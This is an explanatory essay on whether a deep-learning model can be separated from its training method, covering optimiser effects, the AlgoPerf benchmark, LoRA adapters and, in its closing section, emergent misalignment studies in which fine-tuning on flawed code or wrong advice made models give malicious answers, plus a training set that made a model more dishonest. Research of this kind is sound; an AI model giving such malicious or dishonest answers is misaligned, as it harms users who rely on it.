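# Separating a Model from Its Learning Method in Deep Learning

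## What a model and a learning method are, and what a clean separation would require

In machine learning, a program learns to do a task from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Textbooks describe the model and the learning method as separate things. The model is the function that turns inputs into outputs once training is over, and the learning method is everything that turns data into that function. For example, a spam filter on a mail server is a model, and the routine that fitted it to a few thousand sorted emails is a learning method. The server can run the filter for years without the routine or the emails.

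Modern AI systems come from deep learning, which is machine learning with neural networks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes a neural network as layers of connected nodes that pass information forward, with each layer making it more abstract. Training sets the strength of each connection, a number called a weight. Developers usually store a model as its weights and its architecture, which is the plan of the layers and connections.

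Developers save copies of the weights during training, called checkpoints. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) includes the weights of intermediate checkpoints and fine-tuned models in its definition of model weights, along with those from the initial training. A single project can therefore produce many files, and someone could load and run any one of them.

### How training sets the weights

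Training needs a loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's outputs are on the training data. For example, the training data could be three (x, y) points, (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 6), and the model could have one weight w and predict y as w times x. A common loss adds up the squared errors. When w is 0, the errors are 2, 4 and 6, so the loss is 4 + 16 + 36 = 56. For any w, the loss is 14(w − 2)², which is zero at w = 2 and positive everywhere else.

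Gradient descent searches for that lowest point step by step. The gradient is the slope of the loss at the current weight, here 28(w − 2), and each step subtracts the gradient times a step size from the weight. With a step size of 0.025, the weight goes from 0 to 1.4, then 1.82, then 1.946, approaching 2. Training a neural network does this for up to billions of weights at once. Each step usually uses a small random batch of examples, which is why the standard version is called stochastic gradient descent (SGD).

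The optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. Plain gradient descent is one example. Adam, a popular alternative, scales each weight's step according to that weight's past gradients. The learning method includes the optimiser, the objective (the loss to lower or the reward to raise), the schedule of step sizes, and the selection and order of the data.

Usage in the field is looser than this. Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, in the textbook chapter *Machine Learning Basics*, build a learning algorithm from an optimisation algorithm, a cost function, a model and a dataset. "Model" in that list must mean a network with unfitted weights. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) uses "model" in the sense an examiner needs, for the trained predictor that maps any new input to a prediction.

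A large AI system goes through several rounds of training. In pre-training, developers train the network on billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model that has broad knowledge but is not specialised for any task. In fine-tuning, developers train an already trained model further on a smaller or more specific dataset, such as a large collection of radiological images. The starting model for any round is the set of weights that the round begins with.

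Reinforcement learning is another kind of later round. It replaces fixed correct answers with a score that rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones, and the optimiser adjusts the weights to make rewarded outputs more likely. The score may come from human preferences, or from an automatic check if the answer can be verified, as in mathematics or programming. Developers typically alternate between these later rounds and testing until the model meets their specification.

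After training, a user gives the model a prompt, which can be text or other material. Running the model on a prompt is called inference. On the standard account, inference does not change the model's weights.

### Learning and predicting as one function

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, introduce the textbook picture with a newcomer to a Pacific island who has never eaten a papaya. The newcomer tastes a sample, notes the colour, softness and taste of each fruit, and forms a rule for picking good papayas at the market. They write A(S) for the rule that a learning algorithm A returns when it receives the training examples S. *Reliability Evaluation of Individual Predictions* (2022) has the same thing in other letters: h = A(D) first, then h(q) for each query q that comes in after deployment. For a neural network the thing that A returns is a list of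 weights, so the picture has two lines:

w = A(D)

prediction = f(w, x)

Here D is the training data, w the weights, f the architecture that uses them, and x a new input. *ModelPred* (2021) also treats the learning method A as a map from a dataset to a vector of weights.

The notation doesn't show that D has an order or that A may return different weights each time it runs. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David note that their training "set" is really a sequence, since the same example may appear twice and some algorithms are sensitive to the order of examples. Training also often starts from random weights and shuffles the data at random, so *The Method of Gaps* (2024) defines an algorithm as a probability distribution over models, given a dataset. A stored file is then one draw from that distribution, and a second run on identical data may produce a different file.

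But the task itself does not require two lines. A user wants a prediction for x given D, and a single function, F(D, x), can provide it. Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022) define learning this way in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*. They consider mappings from a training set and a query to a prediction, and count a mapping as a learning algorithm if its predictions improve as the training set grows. The definition includes neither weights nor a training stage.

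The textbook picture is what one gets by cutting F in the middle:

F(D, x) = f(A(D), x)

Any F can be split this way. In the extreme case, A returns the data unchanged and f does all the computation when the query arrives. So knowing that a system can be divided into a learner and a model tells us little. We learn more by asking which intermediate result someone chose to store and whether anything they discarded is still needed.

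For the three points from before, the least-squares line through the origin has a slope equal to the sum of the products xy divided by the sum of the squares x², which is 28/14 = 2. At x = 2.2 it predicts 4.4. Once a program has stored the slope, its owner can delete the data without changing any later prediction.

One-nearest-neighbour is a different rule for the same data. It finds the stored point whose x is closest to the query and copies that point's y. The closest point to 2.2 is (2, 4), so the prediction is 4. The method can't make predictions without the three points, so the model consists of the stored data and a rule for measuring distance.

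Least squares doesn't determine where to separate the model from the learning method either. A program could store the slope, the two sums 28 and 14, or all three points, recomputing the slope at every query in the last case. Until new data arrive, all three options give the same predictor, so the answer would still be 4.4 and no user could tell the difference. If a fourth point, (4, 6), is added, the sums become 52 and 30, and the slope falls to about 1.73. A program that had kept only the slope could not make that correction, because a slope of 2 contains no information about how much data produced it.

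The difficulty of separating a model from its learning method predates deep learning. Cover and Hart published their analysis of nearest-neighbour prediction in 1967. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David describe the method as learning by memorisation: the program keeps the entire training set and scans all of it at test time, so each prediction takes more computation as the number of examples grows. Meila (2026), in *Lecture I Predictors*, says that the method has no parameters and no training, though all the data must be stored. Yet Barak, in *The uneasy relationship between deep learning and (classical) statistics*, groups nearest neighbours with least-squares regression and neural-network training under one classical recipe of fitting a model to data and hoping that it predicts well on new cases. For some of the methods in this group, the line between learning and predicting has always been a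 matter of convention.

### Four conditions for a clean separation

A neural network is more like the least-squares line than nearest neighbour, because its developer can store the weights and run the network without the training data. This is a good start, but four more conditions must hold before anyone can describe, swap or examine the model and the learning method independently.

**Condition 1 is that the choice of optimiser affects only speed.** This holds for the three points and the single weight. The loss has one minimum, so every optimiser that reaches it returns 2, and a better optimiser returns it sooner. The condition fails if we keep only the point (1, 2) and fit a line with both a slope and an intercept, because infinitely many lines pass through one point. Gradient descent that starts with both numbers at 0 raises them equally and stops at slope 1 and intercept 1, which predicts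 4 at x = 3. An optimiser that adjusts the slope as far as it can before changing the intercept stops at slope 2 and intercept 0, which predicts 6. Both lines have zero loss, so we cannot choose between them using the training data.

Theory does not guarantee that a neural network can be cleanly separated from its learning method. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David show that SGD learns successfully when the loss is convex, meaning bowl-shaped, so that SGD cannot get stuck in a false minimum. The loss of a neural network is highly nonconvex, and there they can only hope that SGD finds a reasonable solution. Barak defines the candidate models in nonconvex cases as those that the algorithm has a non-negligible chance of reaching, which makes the set of candidates depend on the algorithm. He also points to the training log of a large Meta model, where engineers switched optimisers partway through.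 The log is evidence that the optimiser mattered for keeping the run going, but not of what the model would have been like without the switch.

**The second condition is that one can state the effect of a training step without naming the starting model.** The program that stores two sums meets this condition, because adding the point (4, 6) always adds 24 to one sum and 16 to the other. Gradient descent on the single point (1, 2) does not. If the line starts at slope 0 and intercept 0, training raises its prediction at x = 3 from 0 to 4. If it starts at slope 4 and intercept 0, the same training ends at slope 3 and intercept −1, and the prediction at x = 3 falls from 12 to 8. So whether training on (1, 2) raises the prediction at x = 3 depends on the starting model. Any claim that a fine-tuning recipe makes models more accurate or more cautious may likewise be true only for some starting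 models.

**Condition 3 is that the method was not itself learned.** Least squares meets this condition. Gauss and Legendre worked out the formula around 1800, and it does not depend on the data that people apply it to today. *ModelPred* describes a method that fails the condition. It trains a function to imitate a learning algorithm by taking in a dataset and estimating the weights that the algorithm would have returned. Anyone who uses that function in place of ordinary training is using a learning method that was itself trained, with its own training data and its own errors. A learned optimiser, whose update rule is a trained network, would fail too.

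**Condition 4: learning stops when training ends.** A stored slope of 2 gives 4.4 at x = 2.2 on every query. A nearest-neighbour program that stores its users' corrections can change its predictions without a new training run. If it predicts 4 at x = 2.2 and a user reports that the right answer at x = 2.1 was 5, it predicts 5 at x = 2.2 from then on. Language models raise a subtler version of the problem when they pick up a task from examples in the prompt while their weights stay fixed.

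### What the conditions mean for an audit

An auditor of an AI system often starts with a stored file, or with access to a model that runs from one. Test results for that file apply to the system people use, and to later versions, only as far as the conditions hold.

Condition 4 bears on this most directly, because a system that keeps learning in use may differ in June from the one the auditor tested in January, even if no one has knowingly replaced it. The other conditions determine how widely a finding applies. Where the optimiser shapes the result, a developer who retrains on the same data with a different optimiser has made a new model, and the old test results do not automatically apply to it. A fine-tuning recipe that passed its tests on one starting model may need testing again on the next. A learned training method is an additional trained object that may not be in the file under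 test, so an auditor may have to ask for it specifically.

The file is also rarely the whole product. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates this with GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components. Developers keep changing such systems after release, often by fine-tuning the models further or connecting them to databases of recent facts. The report also describes an "evaluation gap", in which systems tend to do better in tests before release than in real use, partly because many tests are outdated or narrow and partly because some models' training data included the test questions. This gap would remain even for a system that met all four conditions.

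An auditor also cannot establish the first three conditions from the weights alone, because those conditions concern how the weights were produced. A slope of 2 looks the same whether it came from the least-squares formula, a long run of gradient descent or a function trained to guess it. The evidence is in the developer's records, and outsiders know little about how developers built and tested most advanced models.

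## Sorting the parts of a training run, and checking whether the optimiser shapes the result

Before checking the first condition, we need to know which parts of a training run belong to the model and which to the learning method. In most cases, we can tell by asking what would happen if the developer deleted a part after training. The part belongs to the model if the finished system would then predict differently or stop working, and to the learning method if every prediction would stay the same.

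| Part of the run | Does the finished model need it? | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Yes | Model |
| Final weights | Yes | Model |
| Training data, their selection and order | No | Method |
| Loss or reward | No | Method |
| Optimiser and its records of past gradients | Only to resume training | Method |
| Step-size schedule and batch size | No | Method |
| Random changes to training inputs, such as flipped images | No | Method |
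| Initial weights | No, training overwrites them | Starting model; the rule for drawing them belongs to the method |
| Dropout | No, it is off during prediction | Method, although engineers write it into the architecture |
| Batch-normalisation averages | Yes | Model; the rule for collecting them belongs to the method |
| Averaged weights | Yes | Model; the unaveraged weights belong to the method |
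| The three sets of weights in a Schedule-Free optimiser | Only the averaged set | Averaged set: model; other two sets: method |
| Balancing term in the loss of a mixture-of-experts model | No | Method |
| Balancing offsets in the router of a mixture-of-experts model | Yes | Model; the rule for adjusting them belongs to the method |

### Parts that fall on both sides

Batch normalisation keeps the numbers inside a network in a steady range. During training, a batch-normalisation layer takes a node's values across a batch, subtracts their mean and divides by their spread. If the values are 2, 4 and 6, it subtracts 4. The finished model may receive a single input, with no batch to average over, so the layer then uses running averages from training. These averages are stored in the model's file and affect every prediction, but the optimiser did not set them. If the file held a mean of 1 instead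 of 4, the layer would turn a value of 4 into 3 instead of 0 before dividing, even if all the weights were correct.

Dropout sets a random share of a network's internal values to zero at each training step, so that the network can't rely too heavily on any one of them. Its code appears in the description of the architecture, but developers normally switch it off for prediction, so removing it from a finished model doesn't change the model's predictions.

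Initialisation sets the weights that training starts from, usually to random numbers. Engineers often leave this to the software library that supplies the layers, so it can look like part of the architecture. Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues (2025) point out in *Accelerating Neural Network Training* that JAX and PyTorch, two popular libraries, draw the initial weights of a standard linear layer from different distributions by default. Two engineers using the same architecture can therefore start training from differently distributed weights without noticing.

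Late in training, weights often jump back and forth around a good value. For example, a weight might alternate between 1.9 and 2.1, which average 2. Some developers therefore keep a running average of every weight and release the averages. The optimiser continues from the latest unaveraged weights, which would also run as a model but would make slightly different predictions from the released model.

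Schedule-Free AdamW builds this averaging into the optimiser, which removes the need to plan in advance how the step size will shrink. (AdamW is Adam with weight decay, a steady pull of the weights towards zero.) *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) describes the three values the optimiser holds for each weight. The optimiser applies its steps to a base value z. It keeps a running average x of the base values, and the developer tests and releases x. It computes gradients at a third value y, which a mixing constant places between x and z. For example, if x is 1, z is 2 and the mixing constant is 0.1, y = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.1.

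This design caused a fault in networks with batch normalisation. The original version collected the normalisation averages while the network ran on the y weights, then used them with the x weights, which badly reduced accuracy on held-out images. The corrected version runs the network on the x weights at every third step, only to collect averages that match them.

A mixture-of-experts model contains many subnetworks, called experts, and a small router that sends each piece of text to a few of them. If the router overuses some experts early on, the others receive little training. Developers often add a balancing term to the loss that penalises uneven use. This term is used only during training, so it belongs to the learning method. For the same purpose, some developers instead give each expert an adjustable offset, which raises the routing scores of underused experts and lowers those of overused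 ones. The finished router still uses the offsets to choose experts, so they are part of the model.

### How the AlgoPerf benchmark draws the line

To compare learning methods fairly, researchers must decide in advance what counts as a learning method, because a change to the model can also make a run faster. The most careful attempt to do this by rule is AlgoPerf, a competition that Dahl, Schneider and colleagues designed for the industry group MLCommons and described in *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023). They admit that the design "implicitly assumes a clean separation between model and algorithm", and ask whether batch normalisation belongs to the model or the algorithm. They also cite a gain in image classification that Tan and Le attributed to better architectures in 2019. Bello and colleagues later traced most of it to a better training procedure.

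AlgoPerf originally had eight main tasks, including image classification, speech recognition, translation and the prediction of molecular properties. For each task, the organisers fix the dataset, architecture, loss, initialisation, hardware and a target error on held-out data. Entrants supply four functions, which update the weights, set up the optimiser's internal state, select the data for each batch, and set the batch size. The entry that reaches the targets soonest across the tasks wins.

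As a rule of thumb, the training algorithm consists of whatever an engineer could apply to any task. Entrants therefore have only partial control over some parts. They may change the dropout rate in an architecture that already has dropout, but they may not add dropout layers. They may decide when the batch-normalisation averages update, but not where the normalisation layers go. They may filter or reorder the training data, but they may not invent new ways of altering it, since flipping an image has no equivalent in machine translation. They may use optimisers that are themselves trained networks if they disclose what they trained them on. Dahl and colleagues accept that no set of rules covers every case and leave disputed entries to a jury.

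The first competition drew 18 submissions from 10 teams, in two divisions. In the tuned division, the organisers tried five settings of each entry, such as different step sizes, and counted the fastest. In the untuned division, entries received no outside tuning. Kasimbeg and colleagues, in their 2025 analysis of about 4,000 training runs, report that Distributed Shampoo won the tuned division, training about 28% faster on average than the baseline, a variant of Adam. Unlike Adam, Shampoo accounts for how the gradients of different weights vary together. Schedule-Free AdamW won the untuned division and was about 8% faster than that division's baseline.

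These averages make the slower entries look slightly better than they were, because they treat a run that missed its target as if it had succeeded just after the time limit. They also hide a lot of variation. Distributed Shampoo was the fastest on only two of the eight tasks, and no entry reached the target on all of them. Only one entry reliably trained ResNet-50, a widely studied image classifier.

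A second set of results followed in 2026, with 13 untuned entries and a language model as a ninth task. The corrected Schedule-Free AdamW came first. New optimisers like it did not fit the old rules, so the organisers had moved the border between model and method by adding a fifth function, with which entrants specify the weights to evaluate, and by giving entrants more control over the batch-normalisation averages.

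An optimiser's name can be a poor guide to what happened in training. The second-place entry used AdEMAMix, which extends AdamW with a second, slower average of past gradients. It phased in the slower average over 500,000 steps, but the training runs were only about 8,000 to 113,000 steps long, so Kasimbeg and colleagues classify the entry as a well-tuned AdamW. An auditor who asks a developer which optimiser produced a model needs the settings as well as the name.

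Rankings also depend on the architecture, sometimes on very small details. Dahl and colleagues trained an image classifier with AdamW and with Nesterov, a form of gradient descent that builds up momentum. Nesterov had the lower test error, 3.8% against 4.1%. They then changed the stride, the distance a filter moves between readings, in the final block of layers. Nesterov's error rose to 7.3%, while AdamW's was 4.2%. When they increased the step size gradually over the first 1,000 steps, Nesterov's error returned to 3.8%.

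In another test, extra batch-normalisation layers made a 200-layer network impossible to train with Nesterov at any step size tested, until the size of the gradients was limited. Moving the normalisation layers within each block of a translation model lowered a standard quality score by about 3 points with Nesterov, 0.5 with AdamW and 0.3 with Shampoo. Dahl and colleagues find it unsurprising that Adam does well on architectures that people built to train with Adam. So even if AlgoPerf's rules sort the parts correctly, a developer who swaps one part may have to change another.

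AlgoPerf measures the time taken to reach a target error, so it compares entries that reach the target only on speed. Two such entries may still have produced models that behave differently on other inputs. Condition 1 says that the choice of optimiser affects only speed, so testing it requires checking for such differences.

### Many exact fits to one training example

The earlier example of a line through a single point showed that condition 1 can fail, but one of its two optimisers was invented for that example. A similar example shows the same failure with update rules close to those used in practice. Its model has two weights, a and b, and predicts a times the first input plus b times the second. The only training example has the input (2, 1) and the target 5, so any pair of weights with 2a + b = 5 fits it exactly.

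With squared error, the gradient is 2(2a + b − 5) times (2, 1). Gradient descent from zero therefore changes a by twice as much as b, and it stops at (2, 1). If we instead use only the sign of each gradient and move both weights by the same amount, they stay equal, so training stops when 3a = 5, at (5/3, 5/3). Both models have zero loss. On the new input (1, −1), the first predicts 2 − 1 = 1 and the second predicts 5/3 − 5/3 = 0.

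Adam ends up with the equal weights here. It divides the average gradient of each weight by the typical size of that weight's past gradients, so the factor of 2 in the gradient of a cancels out. (This ignores a tiny constant that Adam adds to avoid dividing by zero.)

Researchers call this tendency to reach one of several equally good fits the implicit bias of an optimiser. Gradient descent from zero finds the exact fit whose weights have the smallest sum of squares. That fit is (2, 1), with a sum of 5, compared with about 5.6 for (5/3, 5/3). Equal-sized steps find (5/3, 5/3), the fit whose largest weight is smallest. The starting point also affects the result. From (1, 0), gradient descent stops at (2.2, 0.6), and the model predicts 1.6 on the new input.

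A developer can get another answer by changing either the model or the optimiser. To change the model, the developer writes a as p² and b as q², starts p and q at 0.01, and takes very small gradient steps on them. Each step now changes a and b in proportion to their current sizes, so whichever weight gets ahead grows even faster. Training ends near a = 2.49 and b = 0.02, and the prediction for (1, −1) is about 2.48. To change the optimiser instead, the developer keeps a and b as ordinary weights, starts both at 0.0001, and has the optimiser multiply each weight's step by the weight itself. Training then follows practically the same path to the same answer.

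Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, apply this equivalence to Power-propagation, a published technique that raises weights to a power so that many stay near zero and developers can remove them. They show that changing the optimiser can replace this change to the model. They also raise this as an objection to their own enthusiasm for designing optimisers, since a developer could often get the same effect by rewriting the model. A model's preference for small weights may therefore come from the architecture or from the training script. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, accordingly describes the object of deep learning theory as a coupled system that includes the training dynamics, not just the set of functions an architecture can express.

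Larger problems with many exact fits show the same effect. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) tested nine optimisers on recovering a simple 40-by-40 matrix from too few measurements to determine it. All nine fitted the measurements almost perfectly. Gradient descent, Muon, Shampoo and a version of Adam with one shared scale for all weights came closest to the original matrix, with relative errors of at most 0.313 in every run. Muon rescales the update to each weight matrix as a whole, so that every main direction has equal strength. Standard Adam and four other optimisers that scale or round each weight's step separately had errors of at least 0.337. Standard Adam's error stayed between 0.56 and 0.58 at five step sizes spanning a factor of 100.

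The explanation lies in how Singh's model stores the matrix, as a product of two others. Rotating both of those together leaves every prediction unchanged. The rotation doesn't affect what gradient descent learns, but it does affect what Adam learns, because Adam treats each coordinate separately. Singh found the same in transformers, the architecture behind most language models. How strongly a transformer links one word to another depends on the product of two weight matrices. Two copies that made identical predictions at the start but differed by such a rotation had products 56% apart after training with Adam.

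The grouping had exceptions. Muon did poorly at the step size that fitted the measurements fastest, and one of the separate-scaling optimisers recovered the hidden matrix almost perfectly when its step size shrank slowly enough. The main comparison also used only three random starts per optimiser. The evidence supports the view that optimisers tend towards characteristic kinds of solution, but not that one can predict the outcome from the optimiser alone.

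### What neural networks learn under different optimisers

To test condition 1 on a real task, researchers must rule out chance, because two runs with the same optimiser also differ if they start from different random weights. In *Same Error, Different Function*, Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues (2026) did this for volatility forecasting, predicting how much a stock's price will vary the next day. They combined four architectures with three optimisers (SGD, Adam and Muon), trained each combination 13 times, and tested the models on 564,795 observations of large US companies.

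They differed little in average error, the usual measure. Of the 66 possible comparisons, 59 showed no statistically detectable difference. For the simplest network, the average error was 0.5752 with Adam and 0.5770 with Muon. A traditional linear model scored 0.5671, better than any of the neural networks.

Cortesi and colleagues then compared the predictions with each other instead of with the correct answers. They retrained every combination from three shared sets of initial weights, with the data in the same order. In 11 of 12 comparisons, models trained with two different optimisers disagreed 1.3 to 7.8 times as much as repeated runs of one optimiser. The disagreement was 5% to 17% of the typical forecast error, while the sizes of the two models' errors differed by less than 0.7% of the typical error. Random initialisation can't explain the disagreement, since the paired models began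 with identical weights.

In the twelfth comparison, between Adam and Muon on a transformer, the disagreement was no larger than between repeated runs. The step size and weight decay were also tuned separately for each optimiser, so the study compares whole configurations rather than update rules alone. Volatility data are also very noisy, so many different functions have nearly the same error. Disagreement would probably be smaller on a task where the data constrain the answer more tightly.

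These differences can affect trading costs. Two of the forecasting models, when used to choose stocks, gave almost the same return for the risk taken, with scores of 0.420 and 0.411, but one strategy traded 16.3% of its portfolio each day and the other 10.5%. These figures include years that the models had trained on, so they illustrate how differently the models behave and are not estimates of profit.

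An optimiser doesn't always settle into a minimum. When Cortesi and colleagues continued training a finished SGD model with a step size ten times smaller, the loss fell further and its surface became much more sharply curved around the weights. The original run had stopped improving because its steps were too large. An optimiser therefore affects the model partly through where it gets stuck, which depends on the step size as well as the update rule.

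Pascanu and colleagues instead studied how well a network retains old skills while it learns new ones. They trained small networks on three successive versions of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with the pixels shuffled differently in each version. They tuned SGD, AdamW and Shampoo separately and started all three from the same weights in each of ten trials. After all three rounds, the Shampoo networks had the best average accuracy across the versions. Their internal representations also had a lower effective rank, meaning they used fewer independent directions to encode the images.

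In a second experiment, a network learned the digits in pairs, 0 and 1 first, then 2 and 3, and so on. With Adam it ended up accurate only on the last pair, and reducing the step size did not help. With Shampoo it still forgot a lot but kept some ability on earlier pairs. Pascanu and colleagues suggest that Shampoo avoids wasted changes to the weights by accounting for how they affect each other, and so disturbs less of what the network has stored. They describe these experiments as closer to thought experiments than to tests of a method. The networks had only one or two layers, so the results show that an optimiser can change what a network retains, but not how large the effect would be in a language model.

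The largest models in this group of studies are language models with 1 billion and 3 billion weights. In *Nexus*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained them with AdamW alone and with AdamW plus their own addition, also called Nexus. Standard training often adds up gradients from several small batches before making one update. Nexus takes a small trial step after each batch, so the next gradient comes from slightly shifted weights. It then passes the total shift to AdamW as if it were an ordinary gradient.

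The 3-billion-weight models finished pre-training with nearly equal loss on held-out text, 1.606 for AdamW and 1.602 for Nexus. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy was 44% with AdamW and 59% with Nexus. The Nexus model also scored 8 points higher on harder mathematics problems and 4 points higher on one coding test, but about 3 points lower on a set of graduate-level science questions. Its average over eight tests was 40.3%, compared with 37.1% for the AdamW model. The average gain was 1.7 points for the 1-billion-weight models. The training data was in-house, which makes it hard for others to repeat the runs exactly.

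These results are good evidence that pre-training loss doesn't determine what a model can do, but weaker evidence about optimisers in the narrow sense. Chen and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, their trial steps have almost the same effect as adding a term to the objective that rewards weights at which gradients from different sources of text point the same way. The code changes the optimiser, but a developer could describe the result as a change of objective. The boundary between optimiser and objective, both parts of the learning method, is therefore no firmer than the boundary between the method and the model.

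The choice of optimiser may affect how much of the training data someone can recover from the stored weights. In the 2a + b = 5 example, gradient descent produced the weights (2, 1), which match the training input (2, 1). In general, its weights would be a multiple of the input, so someone who saw only the weights could work out the ratio between the two input numbers. The weights (5/3, 5/3) reveal much less, because equal-sized steps from zero would give equal weights for any input with two positive numbers and a positive target.

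*Which Optimizer Leaks Most?* (Habani, Refael and Lindenbaum, 2026) extends this idea to neural networks that sort images into two classes. In theory, if such a network keeps training long after it classifies every example correctly, its weights come to satisfy an equation involving the training images. An attacker who knows the weights, the architecture and the type of optimiser can search for images that satisfy the equation. The equation retains detailed information about the weights for SGD and Muon, but for Adam it retains only which weights are largest and whether they are positive or negative.

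In the main experiments, on small images of digits and objects, the attack worked best on networks trained with Muon, then SGD, then Adam. With 500 training images, many of the reconstructions from Muon networks were recognisable, while most of those from Adam networks were not. The order of Muon and SGD depended on the architecture, the number of images and the length of training. The paper also states that Adam's resistance to these attacks does not guarantee privacy. The networks are small classifiers, so the figures don't carry over to large language models, but they show that changing the optimiser can alter a property that accuracy tests would not reveal.

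### When the optimiser affects only speed

People usually defend condition 1 with the case where the loss has a single minimum, as in the earlier example with three points and one weight. Pascanu and colleagues accept it for convex problems of this kind. The two-weight example also has a single minimum if we add a second training example, with input (1, −1) and target 1. The only exact fit is then (2, 1). Gradient descent reaches it, and so does changing both weights by equal amounts at each step, if the steps shrink over time.

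Adding a small penalty to the loss can also give it a unique minimum. With the original single example and a penalty of 0.1 times (a² + b²), every optimiser that fully minimises the loss reaches weights of about (1.96, 0.98). Condition 1 therefore holds for many traditional methods, including least-squares regression with enough data and regression with a penalty of this kind.

This defence holds only if training reaches the minimum and the minimum is unique. Large training runs usually end when a budget runs out or the error is low enough, and two optimisers stopped on the way to the same minimum can produce different models. A penalty also does not give a neural network a unique minimum, because swapping two nodes in a layer, along with all their connections, gives different weights with the same loss.

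Swapping nodes doesn't change a network's predictions, however, so a difference in weights alone doesn't show that condition 1 has failed in any way that matters. Cortesi and colleagues' comparison of predictions is therefore more informative than a comparison of weights would be.

The defence has a weaker version for large networks. Pascanu and colleagues review research suggesting that most of the minima these networks reach have similar loss, and that training has a short early phase, which selects a region, followed by a long phase in which the loss is locally bowl-shaped. If so, the optimiser might matter a lot at the start and mainly affect speed later. Some language-model results fit this picture. Chen and colleagues found that Muon lowered pre-training loss by 0.029 compared with AdamW and raised average test accuracy by 2.3 points, and they attribute the accuracy gain mainly to the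 lower loss. On those measures, Muon looks like just a more efficient optimiser. But models with similar loss can behave differently, as the volatility forecasts and the Nexus models show.

Condition 1 therefore does not hold in general for neural networks, although it may hold closely enough for a particular pair of optimisers and a particular use. To check, a developer can train a model with each optimiser, using the same initial weights and data order, and compare how much the two models' predictions differ with how much predictions differ between repeated runs of one optimiser. Adam and Muon passed this check on the volatility transformer. That would justify treating them as interchangeable for those forecasts, but not for other properties, such as how much of the training data an attacker could recover.

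## Checking whether a fine-tuning method can be judged apart from the model it is applied to

Condition 2 requires that we can state the effect of a training step without naming the starting model. The earlier example of fitting a line to one point failed this condition. For language models, the condition matters whenever a developer wants to reuse a fine-tuning dataset on a new model, or asks a reviewer to approve a dataset before anyone has trained on it.

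Mistakes in judging a fine-tuning method can reach users. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) cites a dataset of business skills that Anthropic used to train Claude Opus 4.7. The dataset looked like ordinary training material, but it made the model more dishonest, and this was discovered after release. Anthropic left that part of the training out of Claude Opus 4.8.

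### How adapters change a model

Language models are usually fine-tuned on prompts paired with the desired responses, and the loss is high if the model gives those responses a low probability. Full fine-tuning lets every weight change, so each specialised version of GPT-3 is another file of 175 billion weights.

*LoRA* (2021) introduced a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation, which works on one weight matrix at a time. The developer freezes the original matrix W₀ and adds the product of two much thinner matrices, B and A:

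W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

Here r is the adapter's rank, which sets how thin the matrices B and A are, and α is a number the developer chooses to control the size of the change. Training adjusts only B and A.

For example, a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16,777,216 weights. A rank-16 adapter for it consists of a 4,096 by 16 matrix B and a 16 by 4,096 matrix A, which together have 131,072 weights, or 0.78% as many. The product BA has the full 4,096 by 4,096 shape, but all its rows are mixtures of the same 16 rows, so an adapter can make only a limited kind of change. After training, the developer can keep the adapter as a small separate file or permanently add BA to W₀.

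An adapter has no behaviour of its own because it is only a list of changes to a model's weights. Suppose a network has one input, two middle nodes that each multiply the input by 1, and an output equal to 3 times the first node minus the second. For an input of 1, the network predicts 3 − 1 = 2. An adapter that adds 1 to the first node's incoming weight raises the prediction to 6 − 1 = 5.

Swapping the two nodes makes the output 3 times the second node minus the first. The new network makes the same predictions as the old one for every input, but the same adapter now lowers the prediction for an input of 1 from 2 to 3 − 2 = 1. So even with a complete record of how a base model behaves, we could not predict what an adapter will do to it without also knowing the model's weights.

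An adapter trained on one base model cannot be added to another whose matrices are a different size. If the other base is a close relative, such as a later fine-tuned version of the same model, most of the weights have barely changed and the adapter may do roughly what it did before, though a developer would have to test this.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on 6,000 coding requests paired with responses that contained undisclosed security flaws. They then asked the models questions unrelated to code. Some of the answers were malicious, on subjects including misogyny and the destruction of humanity. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

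The rate varied widely between starting models. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, give the original figures as about 20% of answers for GPT-4o, about 50% for GPT-4.1 and 4.7% for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba. Part of the gap may come from differences in the fine-tuning recipe. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that OpenAI does not give details of the service outsiders use to fine-tune its models.

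The effect did not appear in two controls, one that trained on secure answers to the same requests and one that trained on insecure code that the users in the examples had asked for, for instance to teach a class about security. The effect therefore depended on both the insecure code and the request that came before it.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI extended the experiment. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance, with a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one for each question. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o three times on each set of answers and tested it on 44 unrelated prompts. All the wrong-answer sets caused broad misalignment and none of the correct ones did. After training on wrong advice about cars, for example, GPT-4o answered a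 request for ways to make money quickly by suggesting a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong answers, which are harder to spot by reading the data, had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong ones.

Wang and colleagues also repeated the work on a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training. With ordinary fine-tuning, the lack of safety training made little difference. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the reasoning model o3-mini for wrong answers, and the version of o3-mini without safety training became substantially more misaligned than the normal one. So whether the starting model's safety training mattered depended on the fine-tuning method.

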